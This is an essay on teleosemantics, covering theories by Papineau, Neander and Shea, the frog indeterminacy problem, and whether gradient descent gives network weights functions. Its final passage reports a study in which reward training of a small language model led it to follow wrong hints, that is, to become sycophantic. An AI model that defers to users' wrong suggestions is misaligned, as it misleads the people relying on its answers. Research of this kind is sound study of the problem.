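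A flattering belief is harder to deal with, because it may encourage people precisely when it is false. Papineau allows that such a belief has two functions, just as large earlobes might both improve hearing and help control body temperature. One function is to keep people enterprising and the other is to guide them towards what they want, but in his view only the second fixes the belief's content. If a woman enters a popularity contest to win $100 because she overestimates her popularity, the belief may raise her spirits, but it will not get her the money. Papineau needs a reason for preferring the second function, and the best one is probably that all beliefs guide action but only a few flatter us.

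### Neander: what the producer responds to

Neander returned to the producer. In her theory, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else, and a sensory system has the function of responding to whatever selection favoured it for responding to. A state *R* in such a system represents *C*, and not some more proximal condition *P*, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing *R* in response to *C*; and
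2. if selection also favoured the system for producing *R* in response to *P*, it did so because responding to *P* was a means of responding to *C*, and not the other way round.

Suppose a tomato puts someone's visual system into a state we can call RED. The tomato causes this state only by reflecting light into her eyes, so selection must have favoured responses to the light as well as to red things. But her ancestors' eyes responded to light as a means of responding to red things, not the other way round. RED therefore means that something red is present. If an unusual background makes a grey patch look red to her, the state misrepresents the patch.

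Neander does not need the state to have guaranteed its content, as Dretske does, and unlike Millikan she counts only properties that can cause the state. No animal's eyes are sensitive to nutritional value as such, so selection cannot have favoured eyes for that sensitivity. When a frog snaps at an insect, Neander's theory implies that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, while Millikan's implies that it represents food. Neander's answer fits better with mainstream theories of vision, on which the visual system has to represent an object's surface features before anything deeper.

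The emphasis on causes also limits the theory. Millikan points out that we can think about tomorrow even though tomorrow can't cause our thoughts about it. Neander can reply that her theory covers only perception. But perception may raise a similar problem, since we judge distance partly by visual cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it. Todd Ganson argues that Neander's theory cannot account for this.

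### Shea: what the whole system achieves

Nicholas Shea doubts that we can find a consumer for every representation in a brain. Signals travel forwards, backwards and sideways through its circuits, and there may be no single part that takes in representations and produces behaviour. He therefore starts with what the whole system achieves.

The outcome must first be robust, meaning the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different relevant external conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this requirement. If it also closes them when the light changes, it barely meets it. A ball that shakes itself until it reaches the bottom of a crater fails the requirement because it shakes in the same way whatever happens to it.

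Something must also have stabilized the outcome, so that its past effects help to explain why the system produces it now. Shea accepts three ways this can happen: natural selection, learning from feedback, and the survival of the individual organism. In learning from feedback, a woman in an experiment might press a certain key because pressing it earlier won her points. The points help to explain what she does even if we don't know why they reward her. Survival can stabilize the behavior of an *E. coli* bacterium, which swims straight until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles into a random new direction. Tumbling often takes the bacterium out of danger, which helps to explain why it is still alive to tumble again. Shea does not attribute functions to everything that persists because of its effects. For example, a hose may keep leaking because the gas poisons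 everyone who comes to mend it, but this does not give the leak a function.

Finally, the system must achieve the outcome by using internal components and exploiting their relations to the world. Such a relation may be a correlation between a component and an external condition, or a structural correspondence, like the one between the distances on a map and the distances on the ground. A component's content depends on which of these relations directly explains how the system achieved its outcomes. Shea calls the theory "varitel semantics", partly because it allows more than one kind of relation.

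Shea's theory suits brains better than a theory that requires separate consumers, but it may share some of Millikan's and Papineau's difficulty in choosing which condition is the content. It is also less tied to history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shea allows a system's functions to come from design, so selection, learning and survival are not strictly necessary for representation.

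### Do bacteria represent anything?

Tyler Burge's main objection, published in 2010, is that these theories attribute representation to too many things. He thinks we should say that a system represents something only if saying so helps to explain, in a distinctively psychological way, what the system does. Teleosemantic theories apply to plants and bacteria, but he argues that we can explain their behaviour just as well without mentioning representation. De Sá Pereira agrees with Burge that Dretske's theory trivializes the notion of representation by extending it so far. Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations. Shea's requirements are stricter, but many bacteria and plants still seem to meet them.

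*E. coli* shows why the objection is attractive. The chemistry inside the bacterium explains why it tumbles, and the past benefits of that chemistry explain why bacteria have it. Adding that the bacterium represents danger seems to explain nothing more.

Some philosophers accept that bacteria have representations and deny that this is a problem. Marc Artiga argues that Burge assumes what he needs to prove when he claims that representation explains nothing in such simple organisms. Shea argues that contents do explain something, because they connect what happens inside a system to the outside conditions on which its success depends. For example, we could say that an *E. coli* bacterium tumbled uselessly because it misrepresented the water ahead as harmful. Such a tumble really does differ from a useful one, but we could also describe the difference by saying that something other than a harmful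 chemical set off the detector.

Others make the theories stricter. Peter Schulte borrows Burge's own test and proposes that a sensory state represents something only if the system that produces it has constancy mechanisms. Because of such mechanisms, a man who walks away from us does not seem to shrink, although his image on our retinas gets smaller. Patrick Butlin instead requires an "active consumer", in which one process generates behaviour and a separate process adjusts it to the circumstances.

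With either addition, the theories can still use functions to determine what a state represents, but functions alone would no longer explain why it represents anything. A teleosemanticist would also have to explain why representation requires constancy or an active consumer.

### From signals to human belief

Millikan's theory works best for signals between animals, where the producer and consumer are easy to tell apart. To extend it to beliefs, she uses derived functions, like that of an antibody against a new germ. Millikan (1995), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, remarks that many people are surprised that something entirely new and found in only one individual can have a biological function. Babies, for example, probably have a mechanism for learning to recognize individual people by their faces. When a baby learns his father's face, the new state in his brain has the function of keeping track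 of that man.

Shea accepts this example but doubts it applies to most human learning. Suppose a woman learns the song of a loon, a water bird, through a general ability to find patterns in what she hears. That ability evolved to find useful patterns of any kind, so it does not settle whether her new state is for keeping track of loons, of this loon or of a certain sequence of sounds. Shea thinks the state may acquire a more definite function once it guides her behaviour and she learns from the results. But his book deliberately leaves out beliefs, desires and conscious states, and he offers his theory for the simpler representations that cognitive scientists find in brains.

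Neander's theory is also limited to perception. Dretske's theory extends to beliefs people learn from things they have encountered, such as the belief that a light is on. Papineau's theory has the widest scope, because he designed it for creatures that combine many beliefs and desires, but it relies on his unfinished account of how concepts get their contents and combine.

Abstract beliefs are difficult for all of these theories to explain. Quarks are always present, so a state cannot be about quarks merely because they were present whenever it proved useful. We also think about things that do not exist or lie in the future, and these cannot have helped our ancestors. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke has argued that this is a special problem for explaining content by function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that no naturalistic theory yet makes it perfectly clear how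 we think about democracy, quarks or even carburettors. That is a fair defence of teleosemantics against its rivals, but it does not show how to extend an account of the bee's dance to an astronomer's belief about a distant galaxy.

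## Why does a history of selection leave several contents open?

Teleosemantics has trouble even with simple animals. A frog snaps at a passing fly because of a state in its brain, and the history of frogs explains why it has such states. But that explanation includes several facts about the things frogs caught: they were small, dark and moving, they were flies, and they were food. If the state's content depends on its function, we need to know which of these facts the function concerns. A function or a content is determinate when the facts pick out only one candidate. Critics of teleosemantics doubt that facts about selection can do this.

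### Magnets, frogs and antelopes

Philosophers often speak of "the indeterminacy problem", but there are at least three.

One question that a history of selection leaves open is whether a state represents something nearby or something more distant. In 1986 Dretske gave the example of ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which respond to magnetic north and steer them down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may follow it upwards and die. This looks like a natural case of misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen. But perhaps they only have the function of indicating local magnetic north, in which case the bacteria made no mistake, because the bar magnet changed that direction.

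Selection doesn't settle whether the bacteria's state represents magnetic north or safe water, since the magnets led bacteria to safe water by responding to the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a second way of finding safe water wouldn't settle it either. If the bacteria could also detect dim light, their state might represent "magnetic north or less light". The same question arose about the chair and the light it reflects, and it arises for language models, whose states might be about the world or only about text. Dretske's appeal to learning and Neander's condition about means were both attempts to show that our state represents the chair. Neander's condition would not show that the bacteria's state represents the oxygen-free sediment, however, because on her theory a sensory state represents only what can cause it. A chair causes the light that enters our eyes,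 but a lack of oxygen doesn't cause the earth's magnetic field.

A different problem arises when two properties always occur together. A leopard frog cannot tell a fly from a pellet, or from anything else that is small and dark and moves at the right speed. In 1990 Fodor asked readers to suppose, unrealistically, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and vice versa. Snapping at either would then have been equally useful to frogs, and we can describe the frog's detector as being for either. But the choice affects what counts as an error. If someone fires a pellet past the frog, the detector's state is false if it means "fly" but true if it means "small, dark, moving thing". Fodor objected that if the content depends on which description we choose, teleosemantics has not explained it in natural terms.

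Neander's antelope example shows that selection can leave a function open even without such a neat coincidence. Suppose a new form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, spreads through a population of antelopes. They take up more oxygen, so they can move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. Better food makes them healthier, quicker to escape predators and more attractive to mates, so they leave more offspring. The haemoglobin spread because of all these effects, so all of them seem to be its function. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog to catch them and get food, and so to survive and reproduce. Even if half the small, dark things around the pond were inedible, both the look of the prey and its food value would help to explain why frogs have the detector.

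### Sorting by size and sorting by colour

Many teleosemanticists have tried to narrow the choice with a distinction that Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, drew in 1984. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes the child's toy that Sober used to explain it. The toy is a cylinder divided into three levels by two layers with holes in them, and the holes in the upper layer are larger. All the small balls are red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. When a child shakes the toy, the red balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection *of* small balls and selection *of* red balls, since the balls at the bottom are both. But there has been selection *for* smallness only, because the balls fell through due to their size, not their colour. A small green ball would also have reached the bottom, and a large red one would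 not.

The same distinction applies to evolution. According to *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008), there is selection of a trait when individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it. There is selection for the trait when having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. There was selection of both the heart's pumping and its thumping, but presumably selection for only the pumping.

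Fodor argued in *Against Darwinism* that if every X is a Y, then selecting a mechanism that catches Xs also selects one that catches Ys, so selection cannot distinguish the two. He developed the argument in a 2010 book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. If there was selection for one of two such traits and not the other, something must be true about what would have happened if the traits had occurred separately. They argued that this requires either an agent who chooses between the traits or laws about which traits selection favours. Nature is not an agent, and they denied that there are such laws, because whether a trait is useful depends heavily on the circumstances.

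Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that selection for a trait depends only on what causes what. Fodor accepted that we can find out whether whisky or ice makes people tipsy by giving them each one separately. Biologists can likewise muffle a heart without stopping it from pumping, or disable one of two genes that always occur together in the wild, much as researchers can alter one part of a trained network. Although the experimenters have minds, they discover a fact about a mindless process. Fodor had also conceded that a sorting toy selects for shape rather than colour because of how its mechanism works. Sober had asked in 2008 why mechanisms in nature should not settle the matter in the same way.

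This is a convincing answer to Fodor's general argument, but it doesn't settle what the frog's state means. Artiga points out that the colour of the balls made no difference to where they ended up, whereas every candidate property of flies made a difference to the frog's survival. Frogs with the same eyes would have starved if flies had not been small, dark and moving, because the frogs would have missed them. They would also have starved if the flies they caught had not been nutritious. Sober's distinction excludes properties that made no difference, such as the pattern of veins on a fly's wings, but it can't determine which of several causally relevant properties the state represents.

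Some teleosemanticists have tried to extend the test by arguing that if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles, so frogs really track flies. But by the same argument, if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to detect whatever was. Goode and Griffiths, in a 1995 paper that Artiga discusses, add that this reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that frogs represent only that something "fitness-enhancing" is present. Artiga objects that Sober's test keeps the outcome fixed and varies only the possible causes, whereas the extended test is about a different frog. The extended test also makes the content of a living frog's state depend on irrelevant facts, such as whether other animals with the same proteins would have been too fast or too poisonous to eat.

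Shapiro (1992) replies to Fodor differently, arguing in *Darwin and Disjunction* that foraging theory, which explains how animals search for food, could not make generalizations unless a representation solved an animal's problem under some descriptions and not others. That gives biologists good reason to care how they describe the frog's state, but they would still need a principle for choosing the description.

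### What the frog's state means

Millikan answers that the frog's state means "frog food", because light, retinal images and smallness never did the state's consumer any good. But an infected fly could kill the frog, and so could a nearby crow, so by the same reasoning the state might mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Neander raises the same problem for a male hoverfly chasing a female. His ancestors succeeded only with fertile females that lived long enough to lay eggs, so he would seem to be in error whenever he chased an infertile one. Millikan replies that a state can have such a specific content only if its producer can pick up signs of the specific condition, and that the frog's eyes pick up no signs of infection or of crows. Martínez argues that producers often can detect such conditions in the relevant sense.

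Papineau stops the chain earlier by asking what the frog's prey-catching system does by itself. If the frog catches an insect but cannot swallow or digest it, some other system may be to blame. The brain state is part of the catching system, so it means there is a flying insect in a certain direction. Papineau once thought the content was indeterminate, because the state could equally be part of a larger system for filling the stomach. He now thinks the idea of a specific function solves the problem. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, doubts this because the frog has no other system for avoiding poisonous insects, so we could just as well say that this one is for catching insects that aren't poisonous.

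Neander thinks the frog's perception represents a "small, dark, moving thing", because the frog's eyes can't respond to food value. She also finds it odd to say a frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet, since nothing in the frog has gone wrong. Her theory still allows for mistakes. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or at their own limbs, which are not small, dark, moving things. Papineau thinks she is wrong to assume that parts fail only when they are damaged, because healthy parts can also fail in unhelpful surroundings. Millikan makes the same point about functions in general, and it seems right, but it shows only that the frog could be wrong about the pellet.

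Other philosophers try to include both the look of the prey and its value. Agar proposes "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes every property that helped to cause the selection. Martínez instead looks for whatever explains why these properties so often occur together, which he says is a natural kind, the fly. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that earlier accounts fail and defends what he calls explanation-based teleosemantics, which also supports the fly as the content.

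Three imaginary cases show the differences. A healthy frog snaps at a pellet, and then at a small, dark, flying beetle, which it can eat. A frog with brain damage snaps at a large, pale moth, which it can also eat.

| If the state means | Pellet | Small, dark beetle | Large, pale moth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | False | True | True |
| Flying insect | False | True | True |
| Small, dark, moving thing | True | True | False |
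| Small, dark, moving frog food | False | True | False |
| Fly | False | False | False |

Martínez describes the choice between "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" as a trade-off between how often the frog's state is true and how valuable its truth is. Suppose the state occurs 100 times, something small, dark and moving is there 99 of those times, and it is food 60 times. Suppose also that each meal is worth 10 units of fitness and everything else is worth nothing (these figures are invented). If the state means "small, dark, moving thing", it is true 99% of the time, and a true state is worth about 6 units on average. If it means "food", it is true only 60% of the time, but a true state is worth 10 units. The frog's history gives us both figures for each content but doesn't determine which figure to maximize.

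### Creatures that love red

In 1992 Paul Pietroski invented a case in which what triggers a brain state has almost nothing to do with why the state was useful. The kimu are colour-blind creatures, and their only enemies, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation gives one kimu a brain state that occurs in response to red things. Its descendants enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf.

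On Millikan's theory, the state means that a place is free of snorf. Pietroski finds this incredible. If someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will run to it. A living kimu may never have met a snorf and might not recognize one in front of it. On Neander's theory the state means "red", so the kimu that run to the flag make no perceptual error, though their choice is fatal. Agar's principle would presumably combine the two contents. Martínez's is harder to apply, because being red and being free of snorf are not properties of any one natural kind.

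Millikan accepts the result and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. She argues that without this distinction a tortoise could not represent something as food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. Price defends her by saying that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that wanting to see red is also a sufficient reason to climb it.

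In a better reply, Papineau suspects that readers imagine the kimu with a general sense of sight, which might also help them find apples or avoid blood. The same state would then contribute to many different successes, and "red" may well be what those successes have in common. If the state only ever leads the kimu away from danger, it is less strange to say that it represents safety. This explains why Pietroski's description is so persuasive, since he gives the kimu pleasures and desires directed at red things. Papineau's reply also suggests that a state's content becomes easier to identify as the state acquires more uses.

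### Is the indeterminacy harmless?

There may be no single answer to what the frog's state means. Dennett thinks this would not be a problem. Goode and Griffiths call the indeterminacy "genuine" but "harmless", because different branches of biology need different descriptions. A neuroanatomist may say that frogs detect moving black dots, an ecologist that they detect flies, and a population geneticist that they detect things that increase fitness. Artiga objects that content would then depend on what observers want to explain, whereas teleosemantics was supposed to explain content without relying on anyone's purposes.

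Bergman defends a version that avoids this objection. When past frogs succeeded, something small, dark and moving was there, and it was also a fly and food. Each of these conditions sets a standard that a frog's present state can meet or fail to meet, regardless of who is studying it. Bergman suggests that the state has all these contents, and that philosophers are arguing only about which one to call "the content". The possible contents are still limited, since nobody thinks that the frog represents distant helicopters. If our language had a sentence indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small, dark, moving thing over there", a talking frog could still act on it.

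Bergman also argues from the fact that philosophers disagree about what a correct theory should predict about the frog. He thinks the best explanation is that no prediction is uniquely right. On its own this is weak evidence, because philosophers often disagree about questions that have answers. His stronger argument is that the rival theories describe real features of the frog's history, and we lose nothing by listing all of these features without choosing between the theories.

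In 2021 Bergman supported the view by a comparison with vagueness. We use the word "bald" without difficulty, although it has no exact boundary. He withdraws the comparison in *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024). The frog's state definitely meets the conditions for several contents, whereas it is unclear exactly which heights count as "tall".

The view would be much less attractive if it applied to human beliefs. A woman who sees a drifting scrap of soot may believe that there is a fly in the kitchen. If her belief could equally mean that something small, dark and moving is there, we could not simply say that she is wrong. Bergman thinks human beliefs avoid this problem because they have many connections with other states.

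First, a buzzing noise, a dark speck or a remark from her son could have led her to the belief. She can also learn new signs of flies, so Dretske's point about learning applies. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore small, dark, moving things when they follow the pop of an air gun. If its state meant "small, dark, moving thing", the frog would now fail to register things that were there, and we would have to say that it had learned badly. It makes more sense to say that the state was about flies or food all along, and that the frog has become better at recognizing them.

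That still leaves "fly" and "food", but the uses of a belief can help separate them. The woman may cover the butter, open a window or catch the fly for her pet lizard, depending on what else she believes and wants. The fly's food value matters only if she is feeding the lizard. For any of these actions to succeed, there normally has to be a fly in the kitchen, so that is what she believes.

Bergman admits that the argument is "somewhat impressionistic". Peter Schulte has suggested to him that the content of the learning frog's state might instead change from one list of triggers to another. The argument also does little to distinguish properties that always occur together. If all flies and only flies were small, dark and moving, every use of the belief would succeed under either description. The woman, unlike the frog, can at least wonder whether something small and dark is a fly, but a full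 answer would have to explain how her two concepts acquired different contents.

Martínez raises another difficulty, about beliefs that no one could act on successfully, such as the belief that there was food inside a volcano during an eruption. Many rules for matching beliefs to the world give the same result for every belief that helped our ancestors but different results for this one. Similarly, an arithmetical rule might match addition for all numbers below 57 and differ from it for larger ones. Bergman is optimistic that teleosemantics can find the right rule, but he has not yet shown how.

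### What a solution would have to show

Anyone who wants to give the frog's state a single content must explain why one part of the story of its success matters more than the rest. Bergman gives an idealized version of the story in eight steps. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision and casts an image on its retina. The brain state forms, and the frog turns its head and shoots out its tongue. The tongue meets the speck, and the frog swallows it. The speck is an insect, and digesting it helps the frog survive and reproduce. A principle for choosing among these facts has to exclude both the retinal image and "insect that will help me have offspring" as the content. It must also allow the state to be mistaken. It can't depend on what we happen to find interesting, and it can't rest only on intuitions about frogs, because people's intuitions differ.

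Bergman judges theories that leave content open by the same standards as any other theory. They must account for the contents that people attribute to frogs and to one another, including why people agree so much more about human beliefs. They must also show that content can still set a standard for error, make sense of behaviour and identify what information a state carries. He argues that several contents may serve these purposes better than one. "Insect" makes better sense of the frog's shooting out its tongue, while "speck" better describes what the state reliably indicates. But his simplest version of teleosemantics also allows the state to represent the image on the retina, which almost nobody believes it does. He leaves open whether to accept this or add a restriction.

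There is also a problem about truth. If the frog snaps at a pellet, its state is correct in one respect and incorrect in another. This is a reasonable way to compare the occasion with past successes, which it can resemble more or less closely, but most philosophers think of truth as all or nothing. Bergman replies that correctness in a representation may not be the same as truth. This may be good enough for frogs, but a belief is supposed to be able to be true or false, and accuracy cannot be its function unless there is a definite fact about what would make it accurate.

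## Does training by gradient descent give a network's parts functions?

A frog's brain states have a history of natural selection, even if that history leaves their content partly open. An artificial network has a history of training instead, so teleosemantics can apply to it in the usual way only if training gives its parts selected-effect functions. Gradient descent probably gives them such functions if the only requirement is that a process keeps a part as it is because of what the part does. It does not on stricter theories, which require the part to have copies and rivals.

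### A network with two weights

A simple example is a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two weights, whose output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Each input is either 1 or −1. The target always equals *x*₁, while *x*₂ is noise that matches the target half the time. The loss is half the squared error, where the error is the target minus the output. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent changes each weight by 0.1 × error × that weight's input. Both weights start at zero, and the network is trained on the four possible pairs of inputs in turn.

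| Step | *x*₁ (and target) | *x*₂ | Output | Error | New *w*₁ | New *w*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.80 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −0.20 | −0.80 | 0.36 | 0 |

At step 1 the noise happens to match the target, so both weights grow equally. Step 2 undoes the growth of *w*₂ but adds to *w*₁. If the same four examples repeat, *w*₁ reaches about 0.99 after 40 steps, and *w*₂ returns to zero after every round.

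Any explanation of why *w*₁ is near 1 has to mention that it passes on *x*₁ and so reduces the error. If the target had equalled *x*₂, the other weight would have grown instead. We explain why hearts exist in a similar way, by what they do. But what a weight does explains only its value, not why it exists, because a programmer chose to have two weights and both are still there. Roloff (2023) reports in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* that Millikan's starting idea was broader. She took a thing's function to be what something like it once did that helped cause it to exist, to be where it is, or to be as it is. The last of these fits a weight.

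It is harder to say that training *kept* the weight because of what it did. Before step 1, *w*₁ was zero and did nothing. It grew because an increase would reduce the error, not because the weight had already reduced it, and training then replaced each new value with another. Once *w*₁ is close to 1, however, anything that pushes it down to 0.9 increases the error, and the next updates push it back up. It then stays near 1 because of what it does there. Similarly, natural selection can maintain a trait that every member of a species already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such selection continues as long as it removes new harmful mutations.

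If this is enough for a function, a weight can also malfunction. Suppose an engineer rounds the weights to save memory and accidentally turns *w*₁ into zero. The weight would still be for passing on *x*₁, but could no longer do it. Training also holds *w*₂ at zero, because any other value would let noise through. So *w*₂ would have the function of blocking noise even though the connection has no strength, just as a closed valve has the function of blocking flow.

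### Functions without copying

Dretske allows functions of roughly this kind, as when rewards gave a state of the rat's brain the function of indicating a light. Millikan also accepts functions from trial and error, but she regards each repetition of a successful behaviour as a copy of earlier ones. A weight that training adjusts thousands of times is not obviously a copy of anything.

Garson (2016) argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that a trait can have a function without being copied. He defines a trait's function as an activity that caused its differential reproduction, or its differential retention, in a population. The synapses between neurons do not reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do. Garson argues that functions based on retention have all the advantages that lead philosophers to accept selected-effect functions, such as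 allowing for malfunction, and that requiring copying is therefore arbitrary.

One of Garson's examples closely resembles the two weights. When an octopus sees a crab, one of its neurons fires. Two equally strong synapses connect this neuron to one that causes attack and another that causes retreat. The octopus attacks, the crab hurts it, and the pain weakens the synapse for attack. Garson concludes that the surviving synapse has the function of causing retreat. But the octopus has not yet retreated from anything when the attack synapse weakens, just as *w*₁ had done nothing before its first increase. If this lack of earlier effects counts against functions from gradient descent, it also counts against Garson's conclusion about the synapse.

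The usual objection to Garson is that soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks a rock's hardness is for resisting erosion. Garson replied that selection takes place in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that scattered rocks don't affect one another in this way. His critics then imagined rocks that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain, or grind one another down in a tumbler. In a later paper, Garson accepts that his theory needs a substantive revision, but adds that requiring copying leads to similar trouble. If a machine happened to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones, their smoothness would not gain a function as a result. Roloff concludes that retention produces at best a marginal kind of function, because retention explains less than reproduction does.

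Weights do affect one another, because training adjusts them all in response to the same error. Suppose both inputs carried the signal, with *w*₁ starting at 0.3 and *w*₂ at zero. The weights would end at 0.65 and 0.35, since neither can remove error that the other has already removed. But neither weight outlasts the other, because ordinary training does not delete weights. Training retains or loses dispositions instead. In the original example, the network acquired a tendency to respond to each input at step 1, and only the tendency to respond to *x*₁ lasted. Garson suggests describing trial-and-error learning as the retention of one disposition over another, and his theory applies to networks most naturally if we describe their training in the same way.

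### A population of one

The biggest difference from evolution is that training usually involves only one network. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that selection does not need a population. He says that a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state tends to be about as persistent as the states just before it. His main example is a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. Someone who tried one random combination per second would need about 10²⁵ years to find a given phrase. If each wheel stayed put once it showed the right letter, the search would take about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and nothing reproduces.

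Arthur applies these conditions to stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of the method, in which each update uses a random sample of the training data. The sampling makes the weights vary. Weights change more slowly the closer they are to their best values, so good values last longer. The small step size makes each state similar to the last. He admits that the variation is not purely random, because the gradient directs it, but compares this to selective breeding. He offers the application mostly to stimulate ideas.

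Arthur is explaining how complex adaptations can arise, and his conditions are too weak to establish a function. A marble in a gently shaken bowl moves at random, stays longest near the bottom and never jumps far, but its position has no function. A value can also persist without being useful. If no later part of a network uses a weight's output, its gradient is zero and it never changes, unless the training rule also shrinks idle weights, as many do. Function depends on *why* a value persists. Near the end of training, *w*₁ persists because its effect on the output keeps the error low, whereas the idle weight has no such effect. The marble stays near the bottom because of the forces on it there, not because of any further effect of its position.

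In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) defend the comparison with evolution more directly. They argue that training favours weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection favours traits that increase fitness. They accept that mutations are random and changes to weights are not, but they think this makes no difference to teleosemantics. They say that in both cases an optimization process creates a clear goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

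Selection among randomly varied copies of a network can push its weights in the same direction as gradient descent. Suppose many copies each receive a small, independent, random change of variance *σ*² to every weight, and each copy leaves descendants in proportion to 1 − *k*Δ*L*, where Δ*L* is the amount by which its changes raise the loss and *k* is a small constant. To a close approximation, the average value of a weight *w* then changes in one generation by −*kσ*² ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is the gradient descent update with a step size of *kσ*².

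But selected-effect functions depend on history, and two processes with the same result can have different histories. In the imagined population, networks with a smaller *w*₁ exist, make worse predictions and leave fewer descendants. Gradient descent replaces this trial with a calculation, so nobody runs those networks. Neander's definition, for example, refers to what earlier traits *did*, and Millikan requires a comparison between things that have the relevant character and things that lack it. Earlier versions of the same network might serve for the comparison, but they differ from later ones in nearly all their weights, so it would be hard to credit any one weight with the improvement.

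The objection is strongest for a single update. Over a whole training run, each new value of *w*₁ contributes to the next prediction, and the error in that prediction determines the next change. So the weight's actual performance partly explains its final value. That seems enough to give the weight a function on Garson's broad view, but not on a theory that requires real rivals.

### What a gradient measures

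Under natural selection, all of an organism's genes share one result, the number of descendants it has. A useless gene can therefore spread because it lies close to a useful one on a chromosome. Gradient descent calculates a separate derivative for each weight, so a weight does not grow merely because its neighbours are useful. In this respect, gradient descent tracks each part's contribution more precisely than natural selection does.

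The gradient is still an imperfect measure of contribution. Each derivative gives the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, but training changes them all at once. Suppose both inputs carry the signal, both weights start at zero and the step size is 1. Increasing either weight to 1 would remove the error, so the update increases both, making the output twice what it should be. The next update returns both weights to zero, and the cycle repeats forever, though small steps avoid this.

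A derivative also measures the effect of changing a weight slightly, not the effect of having it. When *w*₁ equals 1, its derivative is zero, but deleting the weight would raise the average loss from 0 to 0.5.

Finally, the gradient depends on patterns in the training data, including misleading ones. Suppose *x*₂ matched the target 90% of the time instead of half the time. With updates that average over all the data, *w*₂ would rise to about 0.35 in 13 steps, then fall, and still be about 0.07 after 100. If training stopped early, the network would rely partly on an input it did not need. During the first 13 steps *w*₂ would reduce the error, so on a selected-effect theory we could not dismiss its growth as an accident.

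All of this assumes that each example comes with a correct answer, but in reinforcement learning a language model often writes a whole response and receives one score for it. Everything in a successful response then shares the credit, as genes do in a successful organism.

### Traits that spread along with success

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study this effect with an equation that George Price introduced into evolutionary biology in 1970. Let *s* measure how strongly a response to a prompt shows some trait, and let *T* be the average of *s* over everything the model might write. Let *ω* be the probability of a prompt and response after an update, divided by their probability before it. Then

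Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*].

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if responses with more of the trait become more likely. The other part is the transmission term, which covers changes in how strongly the same response shows the trait. Suppose half of a model's responses contain flattery, and an update makes these 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. The selection term is 0.1, so the share of flattering responses rises from 50% to 60%. The transmission term is zero because a flattering response is just as flattering after the update.

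The equation holds for any change in probabilities, including one made by hand, so a positive selection term does not show that training selected *for* the trait. Soubki and colleagues themselves describe the equation as an accounting mechanism.

They began with a toy policy, a table of probabilities for 16 possible actions in response to each of 512 prompts. Each of the 8,192 combinations had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward. Some combinations also had a trait that did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common if it tended to go with high quality and less common if it tended to go with low quality. In Sober's terms, this is a clear case of selection *of* a trait without selection *for* it, because the trait had no effect on anything.

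The experiment with a real language model is harder to interpret. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a hint, such as that another person had suggested D. In different runs the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control had no hints. The model earned a reward only for correct answers. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses to each question. The researchers repeated every condition three times. They then tested for sycophancy on 512 questions by swapping one wrong hint for another and checking whether the model's answer changed to match.

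Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, the effect of changing the hint stayed near zero. Estimates from the Price equation came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

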